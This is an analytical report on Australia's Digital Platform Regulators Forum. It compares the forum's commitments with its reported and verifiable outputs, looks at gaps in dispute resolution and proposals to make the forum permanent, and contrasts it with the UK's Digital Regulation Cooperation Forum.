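These figures do not show how common such problems are, since many people would not think of complaining about a platform to a telecommunications ombudsman. The ombudsman also recommended a new external body and favoured a "Communications Ombudsman", which could expand its own role. Still, the complaints are good evidence of a gap. The new framework would give someone who loses money to a scam on a platform a route to an external body, but it would not give that route to a small business that loses its customers because a platform wrongly closes its account.

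Under the forum's work program, members will look for disputes that neither the scams framework nor other schemes cover. Where they find gaps, they will work with government, industry and civil society to identify ways to extend external dispute resolution. These commitments are modest, given that the ACCC had already recommended an ombuds scheme and the ombudsman had described the kinds of complaint it could not handle. But a joint study could still be useful, because it could establish which existing bodies people use, which complaints remain, and whether one new scheme would be better than extending several old ones.

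In a joint statement for Privacy Awareness Week in May 2026, DP-REG (2026) repeated these commitments and its support for minimum internal dispute resolution standards, but did not call for an ombuds scheme. The members argued that good complaint handling can reveal wider problems in a business and improve its services. They also cited a finding by the Society of Consumer Affairs Professionals that each dollar spent on complaints could return up to $10. That figure is a maximum, so it does not show what a typical platform would gain.

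The statement also shows how hard it can be to find the right place to complain. The members advised people to report problems to the platform, then linked to four separate pages, one for each regulator. Someone with a clear privacy or online safety complaint can choose between them easily enough, but someone who has lost access to an account might not know which to choose, or whether any of the four could get the account back.

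DP-REG also promised to release a paper on dispute resolution in 2026. It appears not to have done so by early December, so there are no published findings yet on the size of the gap or the best way to fill it.

The government has begun to act on at least some complaints. According to Information Age, Communications Minister Anika Wells said the duty of care law would introduce external dispute resolution pathways. The proposals behind the law also included a requirement for services to have an internal dispute resolution process, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*. Because the law concerns online safety, these measures seem more likely to help someone who has suffered abuse than someone disputing a fee or trying to return a faulty product.

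## What the forum promised and what it reported

The forum has usually published the documents it announced. In a July 2023 communique, the OAIC promised a paper on language models "shortly", and the forum released it that November. The forum reported starting a paper on immersive technologies in 2024–25 and released it in September 2025. Work that does not end in a document, such as workshops and staff training, is much harder to confirm.

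### The record by year

The table compares the forum's main commitments in each financial year with what it reported and what outsiders can check.

| Year | Main commitments | What the forum reported | Public confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Study algorithms; increase platforms' transparency; collaborate and build capacity | Drafting a paper on algorithms; studying language models; a submission to the Senate inquiry into digital platforms; workshops on algorithms and industry codes | Both papers and the submission are public. The workshops left no public record. |
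| 2023–24 | The same three, plus generative AI | The language-model paper; two submissions on AI; an appearance before the Senate inquiry; a website; a submission on social media, "prepared"; work to reduce overlap in transparency arrangements | The paper, submissions and website are public, and Parliament's report covers the appearance. Nothing public confirms that overlap fell. |
| 2024–25 | Build regulatory and information-sharing capability; collaborate on new regulation; engage with industry and government; respond to new technologies, including AI | The multimodal paper; the guardrails submission; the social media submission, "provided"; a statement on the ACCC's final report; skills sessions and panel discussions | The paper, submissions and statement are public. Outsiders cannot check the internal skills sessions. |
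| 2025–26 | The same two-year priorities; from 2026, also a memorandum and work on dispute resolution | No yearly wrap found | The immersive technologies paper, a statement on complaint handling and the signed memorandum are public. |

As of early December 2026, more than five months after the end of 2025–26, the forum does not appear to have published a yearly wrap for that year. It published its summary of 2022–23 on 4 July 2023 and its wrap for 2023–24 on 25 July 2024, each within a month of the end of the year. The members' separate annual reports may describe some of the work done in 2025–26, but they are not a joint account.

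The listings on the forum's website are incomplete. In March 2026, DP-REG's publications page omitted the wrap for 2024–25 and the October 2024 guardrails submission. Its *News and media* page has no entries between September 2024 and May 2026, although the forum issued a joint statement and its fourth working paper in that time. A wrap for 2025–26 could therefore exist without appearing on either page.

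### How the reports count activity

The wraps mostly list what the members did. Neither gives the number of workshops, the number of staff who attended, or the time the four agencies spent on joint work.

Some entries recur from one report to the next. In each of the three years with a report, the members said they had collaborated on consumer research. In two successive reports, they said the forum "continues to actively participate" in the International Network for Digital Regulation Cooperation, which links it with similar forums in the United Kingdom, Ireland, the Netherlands and Canada. Continuing work belongs in each report, but these entries don't include enough detail to show what was new.

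DP-REG reported the same submission to a parliamentary committee on social media in two wraps, so anyone who adds up the entries will count it twice. In its 2023–24 wrap, DP-REG wrote that it had "prepared" the submission, and in the next, that it had "provided" it in July 2024. Both descriptions are probably accurate, since the publications page dates the submission to 5 July, five days into the new financial year.

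Dates in the reports also differ from those in other records. According to the 2024–25 wrap, the forum published its multimodal paper in August 2024, and the publications page lists 19 August. The forum's news page and eSafety's *Digital Platform Regulators' Forum* page both give 19 September. DP-REG noted in its summary of the paper that the members finished drafting in August, so the earlier date is probably when the text was finished.

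The same thing seems to have happened with the first two papers. In a joint statement of June 2025, DP-REG gave their publication dates as 1 June and 25 October 2023, but its news page shows that it released both on 23 November 2023, when it launched its website. This confusion may explain why no yearly report lists the release of the algorithms paper. The 2022–23 summary lists only its drafting, and the next year's wrap lists the publication of the language-model paper but not that of the algorithms paper. The forum's founding statement also has two dates, 11 March 2022 on eSafety's page and 22 March on the forum's own.

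These slips are small. They do not all make the forum look busier, and every document involved exists.

The claims about skills and expertise matter more because they concern one of the forum's three goals. In the 2023–24 wrap, the chair wrote that the forum had "enhanced the capacity and expertise of each participating regulator". The wrap contains no staff survey, test or example of a decision that improved as a result. The claim may still be true, since staff who spend several months writing a paper with colleagues from three other agencies very likely learn something, but only the agencies can know how much.

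A few events are easier to check because outsiders organised them. In October 2024 the agency heads spoke on a panel at the Australian chapter of the International Institute of Communications. In 2025 Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney coordinated a series of panel discussions on subjects such as generative AI and digital literacy. Other attendees could confirm that these discussions took place, but probably not what the regulators did differently afterwards.

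### The 2026 work program

The forum's work program made its plans more specific than its priorities had. DP-REG listed ten activities for the following 12 months, in four areas:

- On engagement, members would meet civil society organisations, publish updates on the forum's work and continue to take part in the international network.
- On learning, they would scope a new series of panel discussions with outside experts, hold internal skills sessions and attend external events where they had the opportunity.
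- On information sharing, they would explore joint action and publish a memorandum of understanding.
- On dispute resolution, they would study gaps in the existing schemes and ways to fill them.

Many of these commitments would be easy to meet. Members could "scope" a series of discussions without holding any. The program lists joint statements among its examples of joint action, and the forum had issued them since its first month. The forum could therefore count another statement even if no two members had coordinated an investigation.

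The memorandum was the clearest commitment, because anyone can see whether it exists.

### The four measures of progress

With its 2026–28 priorities, DP-REG published four measures of its own progress. The status of each in early December 2026 was as follows:

- **A memorandum of understanding by 30 June 2026:** met. The last member signed on 2 June, and AdNews' *Regulators join forces on digital platform oversight* (2026) reported the agreement on 17 June.
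- **A civil society activity in 2026, with a survey of attendees' satisfaction:** not confirmed. The forum's announcements up to June do not mention such an event or any survey results.
- **A series of learning sessions for the members' staff in 2026:** not confirmed. The sessions are internal, so they could have taken place without any public notice.
- **A paper on dispute resolution in 2026:** apparently not yet published, with less than a month left.

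A target is a weaker test if an organisation sets it after doing the work. The page with the measures was online by 15 June and probably predates the last signature, but its exact publication date is unknown.

There is better evidence that the members committed to a memorandum in advance. DP-REG's statement of 7 May refers to the work program, which also included the memorandum, so the program most likely existed three weeks before the first member signed on 28 May. But the program set no deadline for the memorandum beyond its own 12 months, so the members may have chosen 30 June when they already knew they would meet it.

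The measures are firmer than the work program in some ways. They require members to hold learning sessions rather than only scope them, and to release a paper on dispute resolution rather than only gather information. But the forum did not set a minimum number of sessions or a target satisfaction score.

All four measures also expire by the end of 2026, while the priorities run until 2028. If the new period starts with the financial year, the memorandum was due the day before the period began, and the forum would have no published measures for the period's last 18 months.

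### Outputs and effects

All the measures concern outputs, meaning things the forum itself produces or does, rather than the effects of those things on regulators, platforms or users. The memorandum is an output, and one possible effect is that a regulator gets evidence from another member sooner and stops a misleading practice earlier. The attendee survey comes closest to measuring an effect because it would record the views of people outside the forum, but attendees can enjoy a well-run event that changes nothing about regulation.

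The members could measure some effects without much difficulty. They could publish how many requests for information they made under the memorandum, how often a member refused and how long the answers took. They could also count how often two regulators sent a platform a single request instead of separate ones. That count would test the forum's claim that it reduces the burden on industry, for which the wraps give no numbers.

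Effects on users are harder to attribute to the forum. If more people recover their accounts in 2027, the cause could be the new duty of care law, a change of policy at one large company or the forum's work on complaints. A small body without powers has good reason to report mainly on outputs, but it should then be careful about claiming results. The chair wrote in the foreword to the 2024–25 wrap that the forum plays a key role in "driving better outcomes" for digital platform regulation, but the activities listed after the foreword do not show what those outcomes were.

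The joint statement of June 2025 contains some better evidence. According to DP-REG, the ACCC used the forum's papers on AI and algorithms when it examined how generative AI might affect competition. This is a specific use of the forum's work, though the ACCC had helped write the papers. Two of the statement's other examples, an ACMA survey from September 2020 and an eSafety report from February 2021, have little to do with the forum because they appeared before it existed.

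### Whether to make the forum permanent

On 23 June 2025, the ACCC recommended making the forum permanent as part of a wider call for a whole-of-government approach to platforms, according to the policy library APO. The ACCC is a member of the forum, so it knows the forum's work well but is not neutral about it.

The other members' support came four days later and has the same limitation. In their joint statement, the members said that with permanent status they would monitor new technology together, carry out joint research and keep regulation streamlined. They wrote that they would "continue" the initiative in these ways, and all three already appear in the forum's earlier plans or reports. The main benefit of endorsement would probably be security, since only the members' own agreement now keeps the forum going. The 2026 memorandum does not provide that security, because it lasts only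 as long as the forum operates.

Funding could make more difference than permanent status, because a permanent forum without a budget would still depend on what its members could spare. Johnson Winter Slattery's summary of the recommendation refers to a permanent forum "with adequate resources", a condition that the members' statement omits. The law firm called the recommendation "critical" because the government seemed likely to pass several overlapping laws that the four regulators would have to administer.

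The government does not appear to have responded to the recommendation. Its December 2023 *Government’s response to the ACCC Digital Platform Service’s Inquiry* concerns an interim report that the ACCC released in November 2022, not this recommendation. In that response, the government supported in principle the ACCC's proposals on scams, harmful apps, fake reviews and dispute resolution.

### Outside assessments

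The forum received its most public scrutiny in the 2023 Senate inquiry. The inquiry heard BSA's objection to the forum's membership. It also heard from the Tech Council of Australia, which, according to Parliament's account, wanted a cohesive approach that avoided "overly broad or piecemeal" rules.

The forum had existed for over a year by then, so the committee majority's proposal for a new coordination body implied that the forum was not enough. iTnews reported in *Gov to stick to current plan on regulating 'big tech'* that the government would keep to its existing course and was unlikely to carry out the committee's recommendations.

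In its wrap for that year, DP-REG reported that its members had appeared before the inquiry and discussed the forum's purpose, governance and future priorities. It did not mention that the Senate committee had afterwards found the existing arrangements inadequate and recommended a new body.

An academic comparison was more favourable about the forum's openness. In *Collaborative Oversight*, Cramer, a doctoral candidate in Toronto, examined public information about the forums in Australia, Canada, Ireland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Cramer rated the British forum the most transparent and the Irish one, which had no website, the least. Australia's forum had a full website with publications, news and a way to contact it.

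Cramer was more critical of what the forums had achieved. At the time of the research, about early 2025, none of the five had carried out any joint regulation. Cramer argued that they needed memorandums of understanding as a foundation for sharing information, and that they should focus less on AI and more on the business models of the companies they regulate.

The Australian forum has since signed a memorandum and dropped AI from its priorities, though nothing indicates that this essay prompted either change. The criticism about AI applies only partly to the forum. Its AI papers mostly covered how the technology affects each member's existing area of law, which is close to what Cramer recommended. But none of its four working papers examines how a particular type of platform makes money and what that means for all four regulators.

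### The British workplan

Like the Australian forum, the United Kingdom's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is non-statutory and has four members, which regulate competition, communications, data protection and financial services. The DRCF's *2025/26 Workplan* (2025) is much more detailed than the Australian program.

The Australian plan probably drew on the British one. Both describe information sharing as key to "leveraging" the regulators' "collective expertise", and in both the regulators hope that meeting civil society will help to "gather insights" and "maximise our impact". The British plan gives more detail on what the regulators will do. For instance, the DRCF planned to review both the laws that allow its members to exchange data and their everyday practice.

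The British forum, the DRCF, named the regulators responsible and gave a date for many of its projects. The communications and data protection regulators were to publish a joint statement in autumn 2025 on managing risks to children under both regimes. The DRCF also promised a publication in 2026 on AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks on their own. The previous year it had proposed updating a 2021 statement on competition and data protection, and it explained that it had not done so because the timing of new data protection legislation had changed. The Australian forum gave no explanation when it dropped transparency and AI from its priorities.

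The DRCF also consulted the public before writing its plan. Its October 2024 call for input received 47 responses, about half from industry and 41% from civil society and academia. In the workplan, it identified where it had taken up respondents' suggestions, such as studying AI agents. The Australian forum does not appear to have held a similar consultation on its priorities or work program.

The Communications Ombudsman's *Response to Call for Input* (2024) argued to the DRCF that people in Britain had no independent way to challenge platforms' decisions. The Ombudsman had an interest in the matter because its parent company runs dispute resolution schemes and offered to help design one for digital services. Despite this submission, the DRCF did not make dispute resolution one of its topics for the year, whereas the Australian forum chose the subject without a public call for input.

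The comparison is not entirely fair to the Australian forum, which has no dedicated staff. British competition law also has provisions to help the regulators coordinate, and they meet regularly about cases under it. The British plan also makes some vague commitments, such as to "maintain a watching brief" on digital wallets and age checks. But with very little effort, the Australian forum could name the members responsible for each task, give it a date and explain what happened to the previous year's plans.
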